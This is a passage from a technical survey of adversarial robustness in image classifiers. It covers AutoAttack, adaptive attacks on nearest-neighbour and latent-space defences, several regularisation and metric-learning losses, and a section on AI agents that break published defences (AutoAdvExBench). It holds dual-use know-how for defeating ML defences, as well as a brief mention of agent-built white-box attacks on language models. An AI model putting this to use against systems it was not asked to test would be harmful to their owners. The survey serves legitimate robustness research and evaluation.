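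An attacker therefore needs an image that is neither too close to the boundary nor too confidently misclassified. Unaltered images of the wrong class meet both conditions, so Tramèr and colleagues made the adversarial image's final scores match those of one such image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images, compared with the 71.4% its designers had reported. A version of the detector with ten sources of noise caught 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the matching loss over random noise, the detection rate fell to zero. The designers had tried the same averaging with PGD's usual loss, but that still produced images that were too confidently misclassified.

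Score matching will probably be less effective if the underlying network is adversarially trained, because such a network's scores are hard to match to those of another class. Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the detector would work on a robust classifier.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to prevent poorly chosen attack settings from inflating measured robustness. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. For all but one of 49 models from published work, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than in the original evaluation, and it was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of the models.

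The first attack, APGD, is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the loss or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. This catches defences that look robust only because the evaluator chose a bad step size.

APGD first maximises the usual cross-entropy loss. If $z_i$ is the score for class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability, the gradient of this loss is

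$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Every term in the loss gradient becomes zero when the network gives the true class a probability of 1. Suppose there are two classes and the true one's score is 20 higher. The other class then has a probability of about $2\times10^{-9}$, which still gives a usable gradient. Multiplying both scores by ten changes no prediction but lowers that probability to about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Large scores alone can therefore mask a network's gradient.

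The second attack runs APGD on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, the targeted difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3+s_4)}$$

Here $t$ is the target class, and $s_1$, $s_3$ and $s_4$ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. If the true class scores 10, the target scores 8, and the next two classes score 2 and 0, the loss is $-2/9$. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the loss. The attack targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

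FAB, the third attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It repeatedly approximates the boundary between the true class and a target class by a flat surface. It uses gradients but can still work on some models with gradient masking. Square Attack, the fourth, makes random changes to the input and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's scores, so it can find adversarial examples when gradients are absent or misleading.

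The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models under each attack, at a budget of 8/255 or 0.031. Bilateral adversarial training and the defence in *Controlling Neural Level Sets* both date from 2019.

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
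| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| *Controlling Neural Level Sets* | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-WTA | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On Mądry and colleagues' network, the three gradient attacks give similar results and Square Attack is weaker, as expected when gradients are informative. On the *Level Sets* model, attacking the cross-entropy loss barely reduces accuracy because nearly all entries of its gradient are zero. Dividing the scores by a constant makes PGD effective again. On k-WTA, Square Attack, which uses random search, beats every gradient attack, a clear sign of gradient masking, and FAB finds no adversarial examples.

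AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, lists k-WTA at 7.40% after another run of APGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks that mask their gradients even though every component is differentiable. Square Attack is partially effective against individual networks of this kind but fails against a simple randomised ensemble of them. By the paper's estimate, these ensembles come close to the best published AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Croce and Hein themselves recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

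### Testing a neighbour vote

AutoAttack needs a score for each class, and three of its four attacks also need the gradients of those scores. If an evaluator uses vote counts as scores, the gradients are zero, so APGD does not move from its starting point and FAB cannot locate the boundary. The measured robust accuracy could then be close to the clean accuracy, as it was for FAB on k-WTA.

Square Attack can run on vote counts, but they provide little guidance because most small changes to the input leave the counts unchanged. With deep k-NN, each of the attack's 5,000 queries also requires a nearest-neighbour search at every layer.

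An evaluator can instead run AutoAttack on the underlying network and pass the resulting images to the vote, but this is only a transfer attack. It also makes no attempt to raise credibility or get past a detector. A serious test of a neighbour defence should therefore include the following steps:

1. Replace the vote with a differentiable surrogate, such as a soft k-NN count, and run a strong attack such as APGD on it. Use the real defence to decide whether each attack succeeded.
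2. Attack all the layers that vote together. An attack on the wrong layer can leave accuracy more than ten points too high, as the ASK experiments found.
3. Search for the neighbours again as the image changes. The neighbours of the original image may no longer be relevant after a few dozen steps.
4. If the defence can reject inputs, count an attack as successful only if the defence accepts the image. Report how many clean images it rejects at the same threshold.
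5. Use more steps and restarts until the result stops changing, and add an attack that needs no gradients.
6. Increase the budget until accuracy reaches zero. At an l-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can keep more than about 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes.
7. Compare the defence with adversarial training at equal cost and similar clean accuracy.

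The budget test takes little compute and can immediately expose a failed attack. The original evaluation of one defence in Tramèr and colleagues' study reported that attacks with a budget of 0.5 on MNIST did not reduce accuracy to zero. This should have been a warning that the attacks were not working.

A small network trained with a fast method can serve as the baseline when comparing how much computation defences need. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with a fast form of adversarial training. Networks trained this way can suddenly lose their robustness partway through training, but the method includes a guard that prevented this in all four runs. Square Attack and FAB produced no successful adversarial examples where APGD had failed, which is consistent with an absence of gradient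 masking. A defence based on a neighbour vote must also store training data and search it for every prediction, so its accuracy under attack should be clearly higher than this baseline's to justify the extra memory and computation.

### Current robust accuracy

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. It was a very large adversarially trained network whose training data included 300 million synthetic images. The leaderboard lists Mądry and colleagues' method at 44.04%, so larger networks, more data and better training have improved its robust accuracy by almost 30 points. The best neighbour vote in the ASK experiments had 45.9% robust accuracy under an attack that only approximated the vote, though its network was much smaller.

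MeanSparse, in second place, shows why the leaderboard also accepts adaptive results. It is the top model with an added operator that sets small variations in the activations to a constant. Its accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than the top model's, but only 73.10% under APGD with a smooth approximation of the operator. Similarly, a transfer attack lowered the robust accuracy of SODEF, a defence that smooths a network with a differential equation, from 71.28% to 64.20%.

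Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on clean images. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) scored between 82% and 94%, compared with 99.44% for the paper's reference model, which had no robust training. A substantial gap remained between robust and non-robust models with the same architecture.

A leaderboard result also describes only one perturbation budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, therefore use minimum-norm attacks, which record the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Robust accuracy at any budget is the share of images whose smallest successful perturbation exceeds that budget. If four images need l-infinity changes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05, robust accuracy is 75% at a budget of 0.015 and 50% at 0.03.

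Scionis and colleagues build ensembles from a pool of attacks by repeatedly giving more computation to whichever attack brings the most improvement for the computation it uses. They tested the ensembles on 13 defences for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and compared the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. The ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 in l2, and on up to 10 in l-infinity. Rankings depended heavily on the budget, and in l2, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places when it changed.

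These ensembles still need useful gradients, so using them against a neighbour vote would again require a surrogate. Scionis and colleagues measure how close an ensemble comes to the best result from the whole pool of attacks, but that measure cannot account for adversarial examples that all of those attacks miss.

### Attacks built by AI agents

Adaptive attacks take expert time, but AI agents may be able to do this work instead. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents can break published defences without human help. An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half its value on clean images. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the defences taken from real research code, and the best combination of agents broke 37%. The same combination broke 87% of simplified versions written as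 teaching exercises.

In an earlier version of the study, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) recorded where the agents got stuck. Of 51 real implementations, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in the required form and made 22 differentiable. It produced a working FGSM attack on 13 and a working PGD attack on 11. When an agent could run a defence but not differentiate it, this was usually because the defence had a non-differentiable component with no obvious smooth replacement. That is also the main obstacle to attacking a neighbour vote. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it.

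The benchmark includes Sitawarin and Wagner's single-layer k-NN classifier, Ma and colleagues' detector based on local intrinsic dimension, SODEF, and Max-Mahalanobis training, which assigns each class a fixed centre in latent space. The published results for individual defences do not list the k-NN classifier by name. No agent produced a working attack on Max-Mahalanobis training, but AutoAttack had already reduced a version without adversarial training to 0% accuracy, so an agent's failure is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

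No model newer than Opus 4 appears to have a published score on AutoAdvExBench, and the 2025 results probably understate what current agents can do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Cost is unlikely to prevent testing defences with agents, since those in the first version of AutoAdvExBench cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

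## Training that preserves neighbourhoods between layers

A defender can also use neighbours only during training, by penalising the network for changing which images lie close together. The trained network is then an ordinary differentiable function that needs no stored images. An attacker can therefore run PGD or AutoAttack directly on the whole defence, without the surrogate that a neighbour vote requires. PeerNets, a related design from 2018, is an exception because it still looks up other images during prediction.

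### Limiting how fast the classes separate

In pixel space, images of different classes are mixed together, and a classifier has to separate them by its last layer. One layer may do most of the separating by stretching the region between two classes, so that a small perturbation there moves the representation a long way. In *Laplacian Networks*, Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018) proposed a penalty that spreads the separation over many layers.

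For each layer and each batch of 100 training images, the method builds a graph with one node per image. The weight $A_{ij}$ of the edge between two images is the cosine similarity of their representations. The graph Laplacian is the matrix $\mathcal{L} = D - A$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each node's total edge weight. For each class $c$, the indicator $s_c$ is a vector with a 1 for every image in the class and a 0 for every other image. Its smoothness on the graph is

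$$\sigma(s_c) = s_c^{\top}\mathcal{L}\,s_c = \sum_{i<j} A_{ij}\,\big(s_c[i]-s_c[j]\big)^2$$

The squared difference is 1 if exactly one of the two images belongs to $c$ and 0 otherwise, so $\sigma(s_c)$ is the total similarity between class $c$ and all other classes. A lower value means a smoother indicator and better separated classes. The penalty for a layer is the change it causes:

$$\delta = \Big|\sum_c \big[\sigma_{\text{after}}(s_c) - \sigma_{\text{before}}(s_c)\big]\Big|$$

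Training adds the average of $\delta$ over the layers, multiplied by a small weight, to the usual loss.

Suppose a batch contains two cats and two dogs, with these invented similarities:

| Pair | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 and cat 2 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Dog 1 and dog 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Cat 1 and dog 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Cat 1 and dog 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Cat 2 and dog 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
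| Cat 2 and dog 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With the images in the order cat 1, cat 2, dog 1, dog 2, the Laplacian before the layer is

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.9 & -0.9 & -0.6 & -0.4\\ -0.9 & 1.7 & -0.5 & -0.3\\ -0.6 & -0.5 & 1.9 & -0.8\\ -0.4 & -0.3 & -0.8 & 1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The cat indicator is $s = (1,1,0,0)$, which gives $\mathcal{L}s = (1.0,\ 0.8,\ -1.1,\ -0.7)$. Adding the two cat entries gives $\sigma = 1.8$, which is also the sum of the four similarities between cats and dogs. After the layer, this sum falls to 0.6. The dog indicator also gives 1.8 before the layer and 0.6 after it, because it depends on the same four pairs, so the penalty is $\delta = |-1.2-1.2| = 2.4$.

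Similarities within each class do not affect the penalty. Lassance, Gripon and Ortega intended this, because making same-class images come together only slowly could prevent the network from learning. One drawback is that changes in different pairs can cancel out. If the similarity between cat 1 and dog 1 rose from 0.6 to 0.9 while the similarity between cat 1 and dog 2 fell from 0.4 to 0.1, $\sigma$ would stay at 1.8 and the penalty would be zero, although cat 1 and dog 1 had become nearly identical.

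The version that worked best in the experiments uses $s^{\top}\mathcal{L}^2 s$, the sum of the squared entries of $\mathcal{L}s$. Each entry is one image's total similarity to the other class, up to sign, so squaring gives more weight to images with many close neighbours from the other class. In the example of cancelling changes, this sum would rise from 3.34 to 3.76 and produce a penalty.

Both versions compare training images only with each other. The penalty controls stretching only in the directions of training examples, as Lassance's thesis, *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020), points out, but an attacker can choose any other direction.

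### Results for the Laplacian penalty

The first experiments tested an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 against FGSM and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation. The thesis added 20-step PGD at an l-infinity budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. It also tested Parseval training, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
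|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.1% | 1.18% |
| Parseval | 89.7% | 1.72% |
| Laplacian penalty | 86.8% | 5.2% |
| Both | 87.2% | 5.6% |

The penalty would look much more effective if judged by FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. *Graphs as Tools to Improve Deep Learning Methods* (Lassance, Bontonou and colleagues, 2021) reports that, at a similar noise level, the penalty reduced the error rate under FGSM from 66% to 49%, and describes the method as a defence against "weak adversarial attacks". That leaves 51% accuracy after one gradient step, compared with about 5% after twenty.

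The thesis also checked for gradient masking by testing each network on FGSM images made on the others. The regularised network correctly classified 69.7% of the images made on the standard network, and the standard network 61.5% of those made on the regularised one. The thesis concludes that masking did not cause the improvement. This is plausible, but a white-box attack had already reduced the regularised network's accuracy to 5.2%, so masking could not have hidden much at this budget.

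Combined with PGD adversarial training at 8/255, the penalty raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 32.78% to 33.72%, with clean accuracy unchanged at about 76%. Both PGD accuracies are well below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for their own, larger network at the same budget. The penalty helped far more against random faults, raising the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 35.2% to 55.6% when 40% of the activations were randomly missing. Keeping classes at a steady distance from each other seems to protect against average disturbances much better than against worst-case ones.

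### Preserving distances within a class

Beshkov, Verhellen and Lepperød (2022), in *Isometric Representations in Neural Networks Improve Robustness*, made the opposite choice and constrained only pairs of images from the same class. Their penalty is the average squared difference between the distance of two such images in pixel space and their distance in the representation:

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j:\,y_i=y_j}\big(\|x_i-x_j\|_2-\|h(x_i)-h(x_j)\|_2\big)^2$$

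If the penalty were zero for every possible pair, the map $h$ would have a Lipschitz constant of 1 within each class. But training can enforce this only on pairs of training images, which do not include adversarial examples.

On MNIST, the strongest version of the penalty reduced clean accuracy from 97.0% to 88.2%. Beshkov and colleagues report a "stark improvement" against FGSM and ten-step PGD, but their PGD budget was 0.5, at which any accuracy above about 10% means the attack failed. They also varied PGD's step size from 0.01 to 1, and ten steps of 0.01 can change a pixel by at most 0.1. Their experiment may therefore show that the penalty slows short attacks, but it cannot show how many adversarial examples remain within the budget.

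### Preserving the proportions of a neighbourhood

Wei, Zhou and Wu (2023), in *Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization*, proposed Local Structure Preserving regularisation (LSP), which keeps the relative distances from each image to its nearest neighbours. Instead of using pixel distances, they measure the original distances with a second network $g$, which learns from the same images without labels. For an image $x$ with nearest training images $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the method calculates each neighbour's share of the total distance, once with $g$ and once with the classifier's output before the softmax, $f$:

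$$p_i = \frac{\|g(x)-g(x_i)\|_2}{\sum_j \|g(x)-g(x_j)\|_2}, \qquad q_i = \frac{\|f(x)-f(x_i)\|_2}{\sum_j \|f(x)-f(x_j)\|_2}$$

The penalty is the squared difference $\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2$, and the main experiments use eight neighbours.

Suppose an image has three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 according to $g$, which gives shares of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. If $f$ places them at distances 10, 10 and 40, the shares become 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and the penalty is about 0.056. If $f$ places them at 10, 20 and 30, the penalty is zero.

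Wei and colleagues argue that, with extremely dense training data, minimising this penalty would control the classifier's Lipschitz constant near $x$, but they admit that this assumption is unrealistic. The shares also do not depend on scale, so a network can expand the whole neighbourhood of $x$ tenfold without increasing the penalty. If the distance to other classes does not grow as well, a smaller perturbation is then enough to change the label. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* avoids this problem by combining a loss that widens the margin between classes with explicit limits on how fast its learned distance can change.

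Wei and colleagues tested LSP with AutoAttack, which makes their evidence stronger than the evidence for the other penalties. The first pair of columns in the table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255 for networks without adversarial training, and the second pair gives it at 8/255 for adversarially trained networks. STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet are sets of small photographs with 10 and 200 classes, respectively.

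| Dataset | Standard, 2/255 | Standard with LSP, 2/255 | Adversarial training, 8/255 | Adversarial training with LSP, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.44% | 15.11% | 47.15% | 49.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | – | – | 24.04% | 24.55% |
| SVHN | 40.60% | 45.74% | 49.50% | 53.90% |
| STL-10 | 17.52% | 23.69% | – | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.62% | 5.28% | 16.92% | 17.63% |

Without adversarial training, LSP lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.3 points, but robust accuracy was just 15% at a quarter of the usual budget. The same network scored 28.0% under ten-step PGD and 62.5% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, so weaker tests would have made the method look two to four times as effective. Part of the difference may be because Wei and colleagues fixed the constant $c$ in Carlini and Wagner's attack at 0.01, whereas Carlini and Wagner search for the value that works best.

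It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from neighbourhoods. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues preserved the distances to random training images instead of the nearest ones. This raised accuracy under PGD from 6.3% to 21.3%, about two thirds of the gain from using neighbours. Accuracy under PGD also depended on the settings, falling to 12.9% with two neighbours instead of eight and to 16.1% with ten times the penalty weight.

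### Neighbourhoods in adversarial training

When LSP is combined with adversarial training, the penalty compares the distances between a clean image and its clean neighbours with the distances between adversarial versions of those images in the same network. A perturbation should then leave each image in the same position relative to its neighbours. The penalty adds only about 10% more computation per training step.

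On CIFAR-10, LSP's robust accuracy was 2.1 points higher than that of plain adversarial training, but only 0.3 points higher than that of TRADES, which reached 48.99%. With a larger network, LSP reached 57.2%, one point more than the best other method compared. On CIFAR-100, LSP reached 28.99%, slightly less than the 29.33% of LBGAT, a method in which a standard network guides the robust one.

The strongest support for using neighbours comes from experiments with small training sets. Wei and colleagues argue that adversarial training needs so much data because it treats each image separately, and that relations between images can partly make up for missing data. With 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, LSP increased robust accuracy from 27.3% to 35.2%. However, MART, another variant of adversarial training, reached 33.1% without using neighbours.

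Adversarial training can also damage neighbourhoods that help classify clean images. Mi, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation*, measured this by classifying CIFAR-100 test images with a k-NN vote on the last hidden layer. The vote became less accurate as training gave more weight to robustness. They argue this happens because an adversarial example starts far from its own class in latent space, so pulling it towards the clean image also pulls the clean image away from that class.

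The TRAIN method trains a standard network alongside the robust one. For each network, it converts the cosine similarities between images' representations into probabilities that one image is another's neighbour. A penalty then makes the robust network's probabilities for adversarial images match the standard network's probabilities for the clean ones. This penalty updates only the robust network, so the adversarial examples cannot disturb the standard one.

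TRAIN mainly improves clean accuracy, as intended. When Mi and colleagues added it to TRADES on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.5% to 65.3% and accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 30.9% to 34.0%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.1%, and accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.031 rose from 53.4% to 54.7%. With ECAS, another form of adversarial training, the gain under AutoAttack was only 0.1 points. The effect on robustness was similar in size to that of LSP, and most of the robustness again came from the adversarial training itself.

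### Averaging over other images

Svoboda, Masci and colleagues (2018), in *PeerNets*, built neighbours into the network itself. A convolutional layer produces a feature vector for every position in an image, which they call a pixel. Their peer regularisation layer compares each of these vectors with those of all pixels in a set of other images, the peers, and finds the ten most similar. It then replaces the original vector with a weighted average of the ten:

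$$\tilde{x}_p = \sum_{k=1}^{10}\alpha_k\, x_{(k)}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1$$

Here $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th neighbour. A small learned function calculates the attention weights $\alpha_k$ from the original vector and each neighbour. If a perturbation has shifted the original vector slightly, averaging over features from unaltered images should remove most of the shift.

This design also makes the network's gradient less informative. The average leaves out the original vector, so for a fixed set of neighbours the attacker's gradient depends only on how the weights change. Suppose one component of the feature vector is 2 in one neighbour and 4 in another. Equal weights give an average of 3, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give 2.8. The attacker can predict this change from the gradient, but not the jump from 3 to 5.5 that occurs if the perturbation causes a neighbour with the value 9 to replace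 the one with 4.

The choice of peers adds randomness. During training, an image's peers are the other images in its batch. For predictions on CIFAR-10, Svoboda and colleagues typically drew 50 training images at random as peers and averaged the network's output over several draws. A gradient calculated with one set of peers may point in the wrong direction for another set, so an attacker should average the gradient over many draws.

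Svoboda and colleagues measured the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes under attack. They compared ResNet-32, a standard 32-layer network, with the same network plus two peer regularisation layers. They used gradient attacks on individual images and universal perturbations, in which the attacker must add the same pattern to every image. The budgets for the universal perturbations are l2 lengths relative to the average length of a training image.

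| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Budget | ResNet-32 fooled | PeerNet fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | l-infinity 0.1 | 59% | 22% |
| FGSM | l-infinity 0.01 | 71.1% | 17.7% |
| FGSM | l-infinity 0.1 | 89.7% | 61.6% |
| Universal perturbation | 4% | 44.4% | 7.1% |
| Universal perturbation | 10% | 77.3% | 28.3% |

The gradient attack was clearly too weak. It fooled the undefended network on only 59% of images, while FGSM fooled it on 71% with a tenth of the budget. This is probably because the gradient attack's steps were proportional to the raw gradient, which can be very small when a network is confident. Even single-step FGSM fooled the PeerNet on more than 60% of images at a budget of 0.1. Universal perturbations are also a limited test, because the attacker cannot adapt them to each image.

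The defence reduced clean accuracy from 92.7% to 89.3%. Doubling the number of features in the later layers raised it to 90.7%, but the fooling rate for the larger universal perturbation rose from 28% to 38%. Classifying a batch of 100 images took 1.5 seconds instead of 0.4.

These results show that PeerNets resist perturbations made with little effort, but they do not establish robustness to an adaptive attack. No adaptive attack on PeerNets appears to have been published. Such an attack could replace the hard choice of ten neighbours with smooth weights over all peers and average its gradients over many random draws. It could also make the image's features resemble those of an image from another class, as Sabour and colleagues did. The image's nearest neighbours would then tend to come from the wrong class, whichever peers the defender drew.

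### Mixing the classes in hidden layers

The soft nearest neighbour loss measures how close each image lies to its own class compared with the others. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, took it from work that Hinton had published with Ruslan Salakhutdinov in 2007 and added a temperature $T$. For a batch of $b$ representations $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the loss is

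$$-\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i} e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|_2^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\|x_i-x_k\|_2^2/T}}$$

The fraction is the probability of picking a neighbour from the same class if closer points are more likely to be picked. Suppose a cat has another cat at squared distance 1 and a dog at squared distance 2. With $T=1$, the probability of picking the other cat is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the dog and the other cat swap places, the loss rises to 1.31. At a higher temperature, $T=10$, differences in distance matter less, and the loss for the original arrangement is 0.64.

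The loss is high when the classes are entangled and low when each class forms its own cluster. Frosst and colleagues trained the network to have a high loss in its hidden layers, while the usual cross-entropy loss still made it separate the classes at the end. Average accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST, from 90.25% to 91.06% on Fashion-MNIST and from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10. An automatic search over positive and negative weights for the loss on CIFAR-10 also selected strong entanglement.

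They attribute this to entangled layers grouping images by features that several classes share. Images that belong to no known class may then form separate groups instead of joining the nearest class cluster. In a two-dimensional projection of the class scores from an ordinary network trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 photographs were mixed with the house numbers. With an entangled network, most of the photographs formed a separate cluster.

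Frosst and colleagues then used deep k-NN to test whether entanglement helps detect attacks. Ideally, credibility would be 100% for correct predictions and 0% for wrong ones. They attacked networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN with FGSM and 1,000-step BIM at budgets from 0.01 to 0.5, and plotted average credibility against accuracy. Credibility and accuracy were more closely related in entangled networks, including when the adversarial examples came from another network. Adversarial examples also transferred less well between entangled networks.

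Neither attack was designed to raise credibility, so the plots show only that credibility falls along with accuracy when the attack does not take the neighbours into account. Frosst and colleagues state that they do not claim robustness to adversarial examples.

Entanglement might make an attack on credibility easier. Suppose that, at some layer, a clean calibration image typically shares its label with 70 of its 75 neighbours in an ordinary network, but with only 30 in an entangled one. In the entangled network, an attacker would then need only about 30 neighbours with the wrong label at that layer to make an image look normal. Testing this would require running an attack that optimises credibility on each kind of network.

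One of their measurements suggests that a network can be robust without separating the classes in every layer. They trained an MNIST network adversarially with PGD and measured the soft nearest neighbour loss without optimising it. Compared with normal training, the loss rose from 1.39 to 2.21 in the first convolutional layer and from 0.75 to 1.97 in the second, but fell from 1.75 to 0.46 in the fully connected layer. The robust network mixed the classes more in its early layers and separated them more sharply later. The measurement covers one batch of 128 images, and it does not show that mixing the classes makes a network robust.

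### Work since 2025

Newer research also suggests that stable representations and robust predictions are different properties. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej (2026) trained small networks on MNIST with three kinds of adversarial training and tracked how their representations changed during training. Ranking the defences by the stability of their representations could give the opposite order to ranking them by robust accuracy.

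*Beyond topography* (2025) tests penalties that spatially constrain a network, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. One penalty made representations more stable under perturbation and preserved accuracy better on noisy images. The noise was random, so this result provides little evidence about adversarial robustness.

Other work uses neighbourhoods more directly against attacks. *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (2025) uses nearest neighbours in feature space during adversarial training. *TopoReformer* (2025) leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans its inputs with an autoencoder trained to preserve the connections between data points at several scales. It is designed for models that read text in images, where the cleaning must preserve features such as the closed loop of a letter.

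## Training that pulls classes apart in latent space

The Laplacian penalty limits how quickly a network separates its classes from one layer to the next. Other training methods are designed to separate the classes as far as possible. They gather each class into a tight cluster and push the clusters apart, so that an attacker has to move a representation further to change the label. Three losses of this kind were introduced in 2019.

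### Learned prototypes

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that adversarial examples exist mainly because different classes lie close together in latent space. Their Prototype Conformity Loss gives each class $c$ a prototype $w_c$, a point in latent space that the network learns during training. For an image with representation $f$ and label $y$, and $k$ classes in total, the loss is

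$$\|f-w_y\|_2 - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq y}\big(\|f-w_j\|_2+\|w_y-w_j\|_2\big)$$

The first term pulls the representation towards the prototype of its own class. The subtracted terms push it away from the other prototypes and push the prototypes away from each other. For example, if two classes have prototypes 8 apart, and an image's representation lies 2 from its own prototype and 7 from the other, the loss is $2-(7+8)=-13$.

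Mustafa and colleagues first trained a ResNet-110, a 110-layer network, with cross-entropy alone, then added the new loss at three depths. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy under PGD was 27.2% with the loss at all three depths and 13.6% with it only at the deepest.

To justify the method, they define $\lambda$ as the furthest an attack within the budget can move a representation. If images of different classes lie more than $2\lambda$ apart, a classifier can withstand every such attack. This argument is correct, but the loss only increases the distance between classes and has no term that reduces $\lambda$.

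At a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255, adding adversarial training to the loss raised accuracy under PGD from 27.2% to 46.7%. Mustafa and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, in which PGD maximised the combined training loss. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 27.1% without adversarial training and 44.8% with it.

They then checked for gradient masking. Iterative attacks beat single-step ones, white-box attacks beat transferred ones, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew, all as expected for a network with usable gradients. But PGD took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel that randomly starts at one end of its permitted range can move no further than the middle.

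### Fixed, evenly spaced centres

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, choose the class centres before training and never move them. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss replaces cross-entropy entirely:

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\|z-\mu_y\|_2^2$$

Here $z$ is the image's representation and $\mu_y$ is the centre of its class. The loss pulls each representation towards its class centre. It needs no term to push classes apart, because the centres are already as far apart as possible. The centres all have length 10 in the main experiments, and their directions maximise the smallest angle between any two. With ten classes, every pair of centres is about 96 degrees and 14.9 units apart. The network predicts the class with the nearest centre.

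Pang and colleagues built on earlier work showing that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between class scores, so it allows representations to spread out thinly. The researchers expected that packing representations around fixed centres would give each image enough close neighbours for robust learning. However, this increases density only in latent space. A network can map every training photograph of a cat to the same point without learning anything about the altered photographs an attacker might produce.

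In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-32 trained with this loss kept 24.8% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 3.6% for cross-entropy. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 92.7% and 92.9%. Centres with random directions gave 18.4% under the same attack, so spacing the centres evenly seemed to help.

### Triplets with an adversarial example

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, looked at where attacks move representations. In an undefended network, the representations of adversarial truck images labelled "bird" by the network were in the middle of those of real birds. Even after adversarial training, most were still inside the bird cluster.

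Their method adds a triplet loss to adversarial training. Each triplet contains an adversarial image $x'$, a clean image $x_p$ of the same true class, and a clean image $x_n$ of another class. With $h$ as the map to the last hidden layer, the loss is

$$\max\big\{0,\; D(h(x'),h(x_p)) - D(h(x'),h(x_n)) + \alpha\big\}$$

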